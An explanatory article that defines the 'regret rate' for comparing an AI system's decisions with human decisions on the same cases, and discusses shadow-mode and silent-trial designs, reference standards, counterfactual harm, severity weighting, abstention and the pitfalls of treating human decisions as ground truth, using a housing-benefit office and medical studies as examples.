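# Regret rate: measuring how often an AI's decision would have been worse than the human's

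## Comparing an AI's decision with a human's on the same case

A regret rate is the share of cases in which acting on an AI's output would have led to a worse result than the human's decision did. An organisation can measure it before letting an AI system make any decisions, by examining individual cases in which the system and a person disagreed.

Suppose a man claims a housing benefit. The officer handling the claim refuses it because two payslips put the man's income slightly above the limit. An AI system given the same file would have approved the claim because it classified part of the second payslip as back pay from an earlier year. The rules may or may not count that back pay as income, so it is unclear which decision was worse.

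The two decisions alone don't show which was better. The employer's payroll records would establish whether the money was back pay, and a careful reading of the rules would establish whether back pay counts. Judging by results as well as by the rules also requires finding out what happened to the man after the refusal, such as whether he appealed, borrowed money or lost the flat, and estimating what would have happened if he had received the money. The possible harms also have to be weighed against each other, which the payroll records can't help with. The agency would have paid out money it might never recover if the AI was wrong, while an entitled person went without rent if the officer was wrong.

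### One case, two decisions

The comparison uses a paired design, in which the human and the AI each decide every case but only one of the two decisions takes effect. Cases differ in difficulty, so if officers decided the complicated claims and the software decided the routine ones, the software could easily make fewer mistakes despite being the worse decision-maker. Having both decide the same claim from the same file prevents the mix of claims from favouring either.

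The officer and the software will often agree. They may both be wrong, but acting on the AI's output would have changed nothing, so those cases can't produce regret. Regret is possible only when they disagree, meaning that the AI's output and the human's decision would lead to different actions. Many AI systems produce a probability or a paragraph of text, which someone has to translate into an action before comparing it with the human's decision. Suppose the software gives a 70% probability that a claim is valid, and the officer refused the claim. The two disagree if the agency's cut-off for paying is 60%, but agree if it is 80%.

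The officer must also decide without seeing the AI's output. An officer who has read "pay" on the screen may pay because of it, and the comparison would then count the AI's influence as agreement. Studying what officers do with AI advice is sensible, but it is a different study. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) built a statistical framework for such evaluations that distinguishes between a human deciding alone, a human deciding with AI help, and an AI deciding alone. A regret rate compares the human alone with the AI alone.

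Disagreements are much easier to count than regret rate is to measure, and the count is easy to mistake for a regret rate. *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), a guide on the engineering blog tianpan.co to giving AI features more autonomy in stages, advises teams to track how often the model's prediction differs from what the existing process does. This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which decision was better. An AI that disagrees with the officers on one claim in ten could be worse on all of those claims or better on all of them. The guide also recommends that the model be more accurate than the existing process before anyone sees its suggestions. Counting disagreements can't establish that, because treating the existing process's decisions as the correct answers gives that process a perfect score.

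### Shadow mode and silent trials

Shadow mode means running an AI on live cases and recording its outputs without showing them to anyone or acting on them. In the benefits office, each new claim would go to both the AI system and an officer. The system's output would go into a log that officers cannot open. The officer would decide as usual, and the agency would act on that decision. Weeks or months later, an analyst would match the log to the officers' decisions and to anything learned since about the claims.

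No claimant can lose money through an AI error under this arrangement, because nothing the AI produces reaches the claimant. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that worked the same way. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's outputs, which researchers reviewed only afterwards. This removed the risk that the software would delay anyone's care. It also kept automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, from distorting the human decisions used in the comparison.

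Shadow mode protects people from the AI's errors but not from the human errors they already faced. If the AI is right and the officer wrong, the man in the example is still refused, and the AI's better answer is only logged. Hospitals using shadow mode also still need oversight. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, which treats "silent evaluation" and shadow mode as the same stage, notes that an ethics board must still assess whether the system meets the legal definition of a medical device.

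An easier way to get pairs of decisions is to run the AI on closed cases from the archive. But an archived file often holds material that arrived after the decision, such as an appeal letter or a corrected payslip, so the AI may see information the officer didn't have. In shadow mode, that material doesn't exist yet. The AI also sees the same mix of cases as the office, in the condition in which they arrive. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends a shadow period for both clinical and office software because a model can raise more false alarms on live records than it did in a test on old data.

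A similar worry led engineers outside medicine to the method. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) observes that when a team changes a system that makes complex decisions, the pressing question is whether the system will make a good decision, not whether it will make one at all. In tianpan.co's scheme, shadow mode is the lowest of four levels. At the second level, users see the AI's suggestions. At the third, the AI acts with a person's approval for each action, and at the fourth it acts without asking.

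In medicine, the same thing is called a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. The practice is also unsettled. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and found no formal guidelines for running them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) makes the same point. So readers of a report that a hospital "ran a silent trial" learn that the AI was kept out of patients' care, but very little about how anyone judged its outputs.

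*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in Toronto of a model that reads kidney ultrasounds of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that sometimes resolves by itself and sometimes needs surgery. From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated its patients as usual, without seeing the model's predictions. A separate research team recorded a prediction from the images taken at each visit and later collected the surgeons' decisions on whether to operate. The researchers also set a cut-off for the model's probabilities so that they could test its decisions as well as its ranking of patients.

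That gives a clean set of paired decisions, but the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction. The surgeons' decision was therefore both the human decision in each pair and the standard for judging both decisions. This was reasonable for Kwong and colleagues, who wanted to check whether the model still worked on new patients. But it can't yield a regret rate, because a model that disagreed with the surgeons would count as wrong even if an operation had been unnecessary.

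### The outcome nobody saw, and the standard for judging

The Toronto case lacks a reference standard, which is the evidence or procedure used to judge both decisions. For the housing claim, it could be the payroll records read against the rules, a tribunal's ruling on appeal, or a panel of experienced officers who study the file without knowing which decision was the AI's. The standard must be independent of both decisions, so a panel that simply asks what the original officer did would not qualify.

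Some shadow deployments can check a model against an independent fact. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted on admission how long a heart patient would stay. For six months, over 1,052 admissions, researchers kept the predictions hidden from clinicians and scored them against the patients' actual stays, which can be established without a panel. But a prediction of this kind has no corresponding human decision to compare it with. A regret rate needs both a check outside the model, which the London researchers had, and a human decision on every case, which the Toronto researchers had.

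It also needs the counterfactual outcome, which neither hospital could record. This is what would have happened under the action that was not taken. The officer refused the claim, so the agency can in principle find out what followed the refusal, but not what would have followed a payment. In shadow mode the human decision always takes effect, so whenever the AI and the human disagree, nobody observes what the AI's action would have led to.

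How much this matters depends on the case and on what "worse" means. Evaluators can use payroll records to settle whether the man was entitled to the money, but they have to estimate whether he would have kept his flat. Their method of estimation is part of the reference standard, so two teams could start from the same pairs of decisions and arrive at different regret rates.

### Where the word "regret" comes from

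Decision theorists have used "regret" for about seventy-five years, but almost never for a comparison with a human's decision. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed what is now called minimax regret. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines the quantity as the difference between what a person could have obtained by acting with certain knowledge of the truth and what they obtain from the act they chose.

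One of Savage's examples is a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit whether or not it is sound. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 from injury if it isn't. Someone who replaces a sound ladder ends up 2 units short of the best they could have done, and someone who uses a defective one ends up 9 short. The minimax rule is to choose the act whose largest possible shortfall is smallest, which here means replacing the ladder.

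Savage called the shortfall "loss". Others had proposed "regret", but Savage thought the term was "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that the person always finds out about the loss. The second objection applies to the benefits office, where an officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake.

In 1982, several theorists reintroduced emotion into the study of regret. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) argued that a person who learns that another alternative would have been preferable may feel a sense of loss, and may give up some money in advance to avoid feeling it. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published their own regret theory the same year, and Peter Fishburn published a very similar model. In *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, Sugden (2015) recalls that the work was independent and that he and Loomes learned of the others only late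 in the writing. These theories compare the option a person chose with the one they gave up. In the same conference session as Sugden, the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg gave the example of a buyer who picks one of the last two lottery tickets, wins a €15 token, and then sees the next customer win €50 with the other.

In machine learning, regret is a measure of performance rather than an emotion. In online learning, where an algorithm makes a series of choices and learns as it goes, cumulative regret is the total by which its score falls short of that of a strategy that had hindsight. Recht (2026), in *Should Have Known Better*, explains it with two slot machines that pay out at different average rates. A player who knew the rates would use only the better machine, but one who doesn't know them has to try both, so some regret is unavoidable. The aim is to make regret grow more slowly than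 the number of plays.

Recht admits to finding the general set-up confusing because the strategy with hindsight is often restricted in what it may do. In a game of guessing a sequence of colours, a rival who knows the whole sequence gets everything right if allowed to guess freely, but may do no better than chance if required to name one colour throughout. The same guesses by a player can therefore have large regret against the unrestricted rival and none against the restricted one.

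A regret rate compares the AI's decision with that of a person who decided the same case, often under time pressure and with an incomplete file. Suppose the man was entitled to £100 a week, the officer awarded £40 and the AI would have awarded £60. The AI's decision has a loss of £40 a week by Savage's measure, but no regret relative to the officer's decision, because it was closer to the correct amount. Savage's loss never falls below zero, because nobody can do better than the best available act. An AI can do better than an officer, so the regret rate has a counterpart, the improvement rate, which is the share of eligible cases in which acting on the AI's output would have been better than the human decision.

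### A name without a standard definition

"Regret rate" has no settled meaning in research, and some of its other uses have little to do with comparing decisions. The most common source of confusion is surveys of how many people regret a choice they made. The website Likelier uses the phrase in that sense, including on a page about AI, *Consulting AI before a major personal decision vs deciding without it*. The figures on that page are less firm than the name suggests, since Likelier acknowledges that no direct survey of regret exists for that decision and that it derived the rates from satisfaction scores and data on barriers to access.

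Researchers also measure felt regret directly. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 participants to imagine following or rejecting advice about airline tickets, a winter jacket and a stock market investment, and then to report their regret after a bad result. Their answers show how people feel about advice but not whether the decision was good, since a person can bitterly regret a sound investment that happened to fail. The glossary entry for *regret* in Statistics for HCI also distinguishes the human emotion from a measure of how a system performs against the best possible outcome.

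The regret rate, as used here, doesn't depend on anyone feeling regret or even knowing that the AI and the human disagreed. The closest research mostly uses other terms. Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, write of a decision maker's "ability to make correct decisions", so a search for "regret" alone could easily miss their work.

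## What the regret rate counts

To compute a regret rate, an evaluator takes every eligible case, meaning every case that falls within the AI's intended job, and counts those in which the AI's action was worth less than the human's by more than a small tolerance. Dividing that count by n, the number of eligible cases, gives the rate:

$$\text{regret rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{V_i(a_i) < V_i(h_i) - t\}$$

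Here $a_i$ is the AI's action in case i, $h_i$ is the human's action, $V_i$ is the value of an action in that case under the reference standard, and $t$ is the tolerance. The bold 1 equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise, so the sum counts the cases where the statement is true.

The value can be as crude as 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, or it can be an amount of money or a patient's health. The tolerance keeps trivial differences out of the count. If an officer correctly awards a claimant £100 a week and the AI would have awarded £99.60, few people would say the AI did worse, and a tolerance of £1 makes the case a tie. But small differences can add up. An AI that underpaid 1,000 claimants by 90p a week each would have a regret rate of zero under that tolerance, even though the claimants together lost £900 a week.

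The improvement rate counts how often the AI's decision would have been better than the human's, using the same tolerance. If the two decisions' values are within the tolerance of each other, the case is a tie. All agreements are ties, because both decisions lead to the same action.

The remaining cases are undetermined, which means they are disagreements that the reference standard can't settle, for example because the employer has closed and nobody kept the payroll records. They differ from ties, where the evaluator has found that the two decisions were about equally good. The formula gives an undetermined case a zero because nobody has shown that the AI did worse. Every eligible case belongs to exactly one of the four groups, so the shares for regret, improvement, ties and undetermined cases sum to one.

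### A thousand claims

Suppose the benefits office runs its AI in shadow mode on 1,000 claims. The AI and the officers agree on 800. Reviewers examine the other 200 and find that the officer's decision was better in 60 and the AI's in 110. Another 20 are ties, and the reviewers can't settle the last 10.

The regret rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The improvement rate is 11%, ties make up 82% (the 800 agreements plus the 20), and 1% of cases (10 claims) are undetermined. If the reviewers had settled those 10 claims, the regret rate would be between 6% and 7%, and that range is worth printing next to the 6%.

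An evaluator could also divide the same 60 claims by the 200 disagreements, which gives 30%. This rate measures how often the AI was worse when it disagreed with the officer, while the 6% rate measures how often acting on the AI's output would have made things worse across all of the office's work. Multiplying the 30% by the share of cases with a disagreement (20%) gives the 6%.

Either rate can mislead on its own. If the office added 1,000 routine renewals that nobody could get wrong, the rate over all cases would halve to 3% without any change in the AI, while the rate among disagreements would stay at 30%. But an AI that disagreed with the officers on only ten of a thousand claims, and did worse on five of them, would have a rate of 50% among disagreements and only 0.5% over all cases. So a regret rate should be published with its denominator.

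A third possible denominator is the number of cases the human got right. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) study an AI that edits an expert's list of possible answers, such as a doctor's list of possible diagnoses. They count harm when the AI removes the true answer from the expert's list, and they divide by the number of cases in which the expert's list contained the true answer. They pair this with "complementarity", the share of the expert's misses in which the AI adds the true answer.

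Calculating this for the benefits office requires more assumptions. Suppose the officers and the AI were both right on 770 of the 800 agreed claims, both wrong on the other 30, and wrong in different ways on the 20 ties. The officers were then right on 830 claims, and the AI would have decided 60 of those wrongly, or 7.2%. The officers were wrong on 160 claims, and the AI would have decided 110 of those correctly, or 69%.

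*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), a later work on experts who talk with an AI over several rounds, goes back to dividing by all cases. Because the expert may change their mind during the conversation, it also has to define when the expert "had" the right answer. That could mean having it in the current round, in two rounds running, or at any point so far, and the number of harms depends on the choice. The same difficulty arises when an officer drafts a refusal and then approves the claim.

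### Accuracy, agreement, wins and overrides

Evaluators already use several measures that sound similar to a regret rate. The values below are for the same 1,000 claims, and the accuracy figures exclude the 10 undetermined claims.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regret rate, all cases | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Regret rate, disagreements only | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Improvement rate | 110 of 1,000 | 11% |
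| Agreement rate | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Officers' accuracy | 830 of 990 | 83.8% |
| AI's accuracy | 880 of 990 | 88.9% |
| AI's win rate | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| Override rate | nobody saw the AI's outputs | none |

The AI is about five percentage points more accurate than the officers. That gap is 50 claims, the 110 improvements minus the 60 regrets. A different AI that improved on the officers in 50 claims and did worse in none would have the same accuracy. The difference between the two AIs would probably matter to the 60 people whose claims the original AI would have handled worse than the officers did.

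*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 800 survive under either treatment, so survival rates don't distinguish them. But the 200 people killed by the second treatment include 100 who would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the first has a regret rate of zero and an improvement rate of 30%, while the second has a regret rate of 10% and an improvement rate of 40%. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour the first.

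An AI can also increase accuracy while causing more harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) measures this trade-off in a system where an AI shows a person a shortlist of labels for a distorted photograph and the person must choose one of them. The shortlist helps if it includes the right label and guarantees a mistake if it doesn't. The paper counts a harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system, and it averages over all cases, as the regret rate does.

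Straitouri and colleagues mainly used labels that 145 people had given, without help, to distorted versions of 1,200 photographs. They paired these labels with shortlists from five image classifiers. On the most distorted images they analysed, where unaided accuracy was about 77%, every system that shortened the list of possible labels did some harm. When they limited harm to 1% of cases, the most accurate version of each system exceeded the limit. On clearer images, the trade-off between accuracy and harm was minimal. A second dataset, in which 2,751 people had used shortlists on the most distorted images, showed the same pattern.

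These results come from one set of photographs and concern people choosing from an AI's shortlist rather than an AI deciding alone. But as in shadow mode, Straitouri and colleagues start with what the person did unaided. They then ask what would have happened with the system. They point out that the definition used by Richens and colleagues starts with what happened with the system and asks what would have happened without it, so measuring the harm in this setting would require deploying the system and perhaps hurting people. The method Straitouri and colleagues use, however, assumes that a person who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it, which no experiment can verify for an individual choice.

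The agreement rate sets only an upper limit on the regret rate, which can't exceed 20% when agreement is 80%. The win rate, a common score in side-by-side tests of AI systems, is the share of comparisons that one side wins. Here the AI's win rate is 55%, or 65% if the evaluator drops ties and undetermined cases. Neither figure shows how many of the office's claims were in dispute or how much was at stake in them, though both sound good for the AI.

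An override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that people reject after seeing them, so it can't exist in shadow mode, where nobody sees the recommendations. It also doesn't show whether people were right to reject them. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two would have decided differently, and they judge it by the payoff it brings. In their extreme example, neither the human's judgement nor the AI's carries any information about the truth. Following the AI always, never or half the time then turns out equally badly, so there is no point in calling any of those rates too high.

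### When the AI wins more often and still does harm

The formula ignores how much worse or better the AI's decision was. Suppose the AI's 60 losses are mostly wrongful refusals, after which people fall behind on their rent, and its 110 gains are mostly small overpayments that the officers missed. The reviewers give each loss a severity weight of 50 and each gain 10, so the losses come to 3,000 and the gains to 1,100. The AI's decision was better than the officers' almost twice as often as it was worse, but acting on its decisions would have done a net harm of 1,900, or 1.9 per claim. Even if the AI had been better in all ten undetermined claims, its gains would reach only 1,200 at the same weight.

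Dividing 110 by 60 gives a break-even point of about 1.8, so the AI does net good only if its average loss is less than 1.8 times as bad as its average gain is good. Readers can do this division without accepting anyone's weights, as long as the evaluator has published both rates.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this subtraction. They define the harm of an action as how much better off a person would have been under some default action, and the benefit as how much worse off. The expected gain from taking the action instead of the default is then its expected benefit minus its expected harm. They leave the choice of default open, and suggest using a standard clinical policy when judging whether a medical decision was negligent. If the default is whatever the human decided, the expected harm is a severity-weighted regret rate and the expected benefit is a severity-weighted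 improvement rate.

So someone who looks only at the total will be indifferent between an AI that does a great deal of harm and slightly more good, and one that does no harm and a little good. Richens and colleagues therefore add a number λ, which they call harm aversion. With λ set at 1, each unit of harm needs two units of benefit to offset it. They tested this on a model of aripiprazole dosing, with no drug as the default. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They found that near the most effective dose, a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm and give up only 2% of the effect.

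A protocol should keep the weight of 50 separate from the number λ. The weight expresses how bad a wrongful refusal is, whoever makes it. The number λ expresses harm aversion, which makes a loss count for more because the AI's action caused it, even if the officer's error would have hurt someone else just as badly. Hardly anyone would object to weighting an eviction more heavily than a small overpayment, but weighting a loss by its cause as well is much more controversial. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, treat both harm-averse rules and Savage's regret as "counterfactual losses", which judge a decision partly by what the alternatives would have produced.

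Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, argue that giving lives saved less weight than deaths caused leads to absurd advice. Someone who has to play Russian roulette, and can choose between a gun with a one-in-six chance of killing them and a gun with a one-in-seven chance, should take the second. If the first gun represents the human's decision and the second the AI's, and the two risks are independent, then out of every 42 players the second gun spares six whom the first would have killed and kills five whom the first would have spared. Gelman and Mikhaeil give lives saved half weight, so the six saved count as three against the five killed, and the rule recommends the first gun even though it is deadlier.

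*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) answers by applying the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. For every 42 people, bail prevents six from being arrested again and leads to the rearrest of five who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble. A judge might decline to impose bail on those figures because harm done by the state seems worse than harm the state failed to prevent, and that choice doesn't seem absurd. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences are consistent, provided that the person ranks combinations of what happened and what would have happened, rather than what happened alone.

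That answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that any particular weight is right, and the roulette player would still be foolish to use one. An evaluator who gives extra weight to harm caused by the AI should also report the totals without that extra weight, so that readers can see how much additional harm the rule would allow.

### Misses that people notice

People can also give the AI's losses extra weight out of self-interest. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) use the term "counterfactual miss" for a poor decision that people would not have made without the AI, and "counterfactual hit" for a good decision that they owe to it. Their main example is a radiologist who uses AI to look for cancer, so they compare a person with AI against the same person without it. Apart from this difference, a miss corresponds to a regret and a hit to an improvement.

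In Lehner and Yeo's invented figures, misses make up 8% of cases and hits 11.5%. Patients benefit, since the average value of a case, on a scale that mostly penalises missed cancers, rises from 0.18 without the AI to 0.40 with it. Lehner and Yeo then add the gains and losses to the hospital and its clinicians that depend on how the decision was made. If the AI leads a radiologist to miss a cancer they would have found alone, a review may blame them for deferring to a machine, and a lawsuit may follow. Such a miss subtracts an extra 30, and reviews uncover 80% of them. A cancer found thanks to the AI adds an extra 5 for the hospital, but people notice only 1% of these because nobody investigates correct diagnoses. For those who decide whether to use the AI, the average value of a case with it is therefore 0.152, below the 0.18 without it.

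Almost the whole drop comes from the 1% of cases in which the AI causes a missed cancer. Lehner and Yeo acknowledge that the result depends entirely on the illustrative numbers. If reviews uncovered 70% of those misses instead of 80%, the value would be just under 0.182 and using the AI would be barely worthwhile. But the mechanism is plausible. If only bad outcomes trigger an investigation, an organisation will hear far more about its AI's regrets than about its improvements.

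A paired study in shadow mode corrects for some of this, because reviewers look at every disagreement, including those in which nothing went visibly wrong. Its severity weights should reflect what happens to patients or claimants. A hospital has good reason to work out its legal exposure too, but if it includes that in the weights, the result no longer shows whether the AI's decisions were better for the people they affect.

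### Copying, abstaining and a poor baseline

An AI can reach a regret rate of zero without improving on the human's decisions, most simply by copying them. A system that reproduced the officers' decisions perfectly, mistakes included, would never do worse than the officers, but it would never do better either, so its improvement rate would also be zero. This is another reason to report the two rates together.

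Many systems can abstain, passing a case to a person instead of deciding it, and this has a similar effect. Suppose the benefits office's AI abstains on a random 500 of the 1,000 claims, and that this removes half of its losses and half of its gains. Its regret rate over all claims drops from 6% to 3%, although it is just as unreliable as before on the claims it does decide.

Dropping the abstentions from the denominator brings the rate back to 6%, but an AI could then lower its rate by answering only the easy claims. It is better to keep every abstention in n and also report how often the AI abstained and its regret rate among the cases it decided. With random abstention, those are 50% and 6%. If the AI had instead abstained on most of the claims it would have got wrong and had only 10 losses, its regret rate would be 1% over all cases and 2% among those it decided. That would be evidence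 that it can tell when to leave a claim to an officer.

Whether an abstention adds to the numerator depends on what happens next. If the claim goes straight to the officer who would have handled it anyway, the human decision takes effect and the case is a tie. If the referral delays the claim by a fortnight, the evaluator should subtract the value of the lost time, and the case counts as a regret if the loss exceeds the tolerance. If nobody picks up the claim, the AI's action was to do nothing, and the reviewers should compare that with what the officer did.

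Abstaining in the right cases can be very useful. Lehner and Yeo simulated a cancer-screening AI that settled about 65% of cases and left the rest to clinicians. Under some conditions this helped patients but hurt the hospital, because of missed cancers. When they changed one setting so that the AI could never clear a patient by itself, the hospital's extra losses from misses fell to roughly zero. At best, the gain for patients was still about 60% larger than when the AI decided every case alone.

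A regret rate can also be low because the humans are often wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of claims, and its mistakes are unrelated to the officers' mistakes. If the officers are right 95% of the time, the AI's regret rate is 9.5%, because 95% of its errors fall on claims that an officer got right. If the officers are right only 60% of the time, the same AI's regret rate is 6%, which makes it look safer even though it is wrong just as often. Comparing regret rates between two offices, or two hospitals, therefore makes little sense without knowing how accurate the people were in each.

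The rate also misses errors that the officers and the AI share, such as the 30 agreed claims that both got wrong in the example. If every officer and the AI misread a rule the same way, the regret rate would be zero, but every claimant affected would still get the wrong answer. An evaluator can find such errors only by also checking some of the agreed cases against the reference standard and reporting the officers' and the AI's accuracy separately.

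## Why the human decision is not the correct answer by default

The easiest way to score an AI is to run it on an archive of past human decisions and count every disagreement as an AI error. The archive already exists, and nobody has to review anything. But the score is inaccurate whenever the people in the archive were wrong, and simple algebra shows by how much.

### What happens when every departure counts as an error

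Take a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit. Let h be the probability that the human is right and m the probability that the AI is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that learning that the human got a case wrong gives no hint about whether the AI did. With only two possible answers, the two disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong:

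$$\text{disagreement} = \underbrace{h(1-m)}_{\text{AI worse}} + \underbrace{m(1-h)}_{\text{AI better}}$$

If the human is right 85% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent, the AI is worse in 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5% of cases and better in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5%. An evaluator who takes the human's answer as correct would count all 22% as AI errors, more than double the AI's true error rate of 10%, even though the AI was right in most of those cases.

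A perfect AI would do badly on this test too. It would disagree with the human in every case the human got wrong, so its charged error rate would be 15%. Rearranging the formula shows where that floor comes from:

$$\text{charged error rate} = (1-h) + (2h-1)(1-m)$$

The first term is the human's error rate, which improving the AI does not reduce. The second is the AI's true error rate, multiplied here by 0.7. If developers halved the AI's true error rate from 10% to 5%, its charged rate would fall only from 22% to 18.5%, and they might reasonably conclude that the work had achieved little.

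A human officer would also fail the same test. If two officers are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, they would disagree in 25.5% of cases. Judged against the first officer's archived decisions, the second would look worse than the AI and much worse than the first officer, even though the two officers are equally accurate.

Errors often aren't independent, since a confusing payslip can mislead both the officer and the software. Suppose all the AI's errors fall on cases the human also got wrong. They then disagree in only 5% of cases, so the AI appears to make half as many errors as it really does. Treating the human decision as correct can therefore make an AI look better than it is, as well as worse. Overrating the AI is a particular risk if the developers trained it on the same office's past decisions, because it may have learned the office's mistakes.

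| AI compared with a human who is right 85% of the time | True error rate | Charged error rate | Regret rate | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the human | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right 90% of the time, errors all shared with the human | 10% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 10% | 22% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Always right | 0% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

An agency choosing among these four systems by charged error rate would buy the copy, the least accurate of them, and would rank the perfect system third.

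An evaluator who knew h could calculate the true rate from the charged rate if the errors were independent. But finding h means checking the human's decisions against some other standard, and an evaluator who has that standard can use it to check the AI too.

### How often people are wrong

The 85% above is invented. Real figures vary widely by task, and many jobs have none because organisations rarely have two people decide the same case.

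In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases separately, and the auditor measures how far apart their answers are, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company whose executives wrote realistic cases for its underwriters to price. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case. The median difference was 55%, roughly the gap between a premium of $9,500 and one of $16,700. Claims adjusters at the same company differed by 43%.

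The book also recounts a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose prison in only three cases. People are also inconsistent with themselves. When software developers estimated the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

In a yes-or-no task, a noise audit gives a minimum error rate. When two officers disagree on a claim, one of them must be wrong, so if pairs of officers disagree on 20% of claims, the officers' average error rate is at least 10%. The actual rate could be much higher, because officers who all misread the same rule will agree on the wrong answer.

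Some of the variation between experts comes from their prior beliefs. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) builds on a project in which many teams of researchers used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis had found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason why the teams' estimates differed, through choices such as which survey years to include. When two AI coding agents were told to hold an anti-immigration belief, each agent's estimate changed only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This is evidence that beliefs swayed the agents less than the researchers, but the agents' estimates could still be wrong.

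Judging whether the human or the AI was wrong requires knowing the outcome. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. They built a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for decisions that didn't fit the prediction. The doctors may have had information that the model lacked, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what happened to the patients instead of counting every mismatch as an error.

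The doctors tested both too much and too little. They tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and those patients got little benefit. They also sent high-risk patients away untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. Financial incentives could explain too much testing, but they can't easily explain why the same hospital also tested too little. The doctors seem to have relied on too simple a picture of risk and given too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Undertesting is harder to prove because untested patients have no test results, but a comparison of shifts when doctors happened to test more with shifts when they tested less supported the conclusion that it occurred.

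Experts' opinions can also become the "ground truth" in an evaluation, the answers developers use to train and score a system. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major American hospital as they assessed five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. The managers realised that the labels recorded uncertain judgements as if they were facts. In their daily work, the hospital's experts handled that uncertainty with practical know-how that the labels didn't capture. The study is a reason not to treat an expert's label as the truth, but it also suggests that experts' decisions at work can be better than their labels.

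Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in Science in October 2026, found a much larger gap between people and an AI. The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue over them and choose which tests to order. The researchers gave it 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and it had to ask questions and order tests step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports an accuracy of 83% for the system and 36% for generalist physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet. Park's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives a figure of 22% for physicians without reference material. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

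The physicians were right in only 36% of cases here, so using their answers as the key would mark a perfect diagnostician wrong in at least 64% of them. Regret is only possible in the 17% of hard cases that the AI got wrong, so the regret rate on those hard cases is between 0% and 17%. The improvement rate is 47 percentage points higher than the regret rate. Narrowing the range would require comparing the physicians' and the AI's answers case by case.

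### When the human has already seen the AI's answer

All of this assumes that the officer decided without seeing the AI's answer. If the officer saw it first, the two decisions are no longer independent, and the measured regret rate can be much too low.

In the earlier example, the human is right 85% of the time and the AI 90%. Suppose the human now sees the AI's answer and adopts it in a random 60% of the cases where they would have disagreed. Recorded disagreement falls from 22% to 8.8%, and the regret rate falls from 8.5% to 3.4%. The AI appears far safer although it hasn't changed. Its advantage also shrinks, because the improvement rate falls from 13.5% to 5.4%. The human's accuracy rises to 88%, which is good for claimants, but the evaluator is no longer measuring what the office would have done without the AI.

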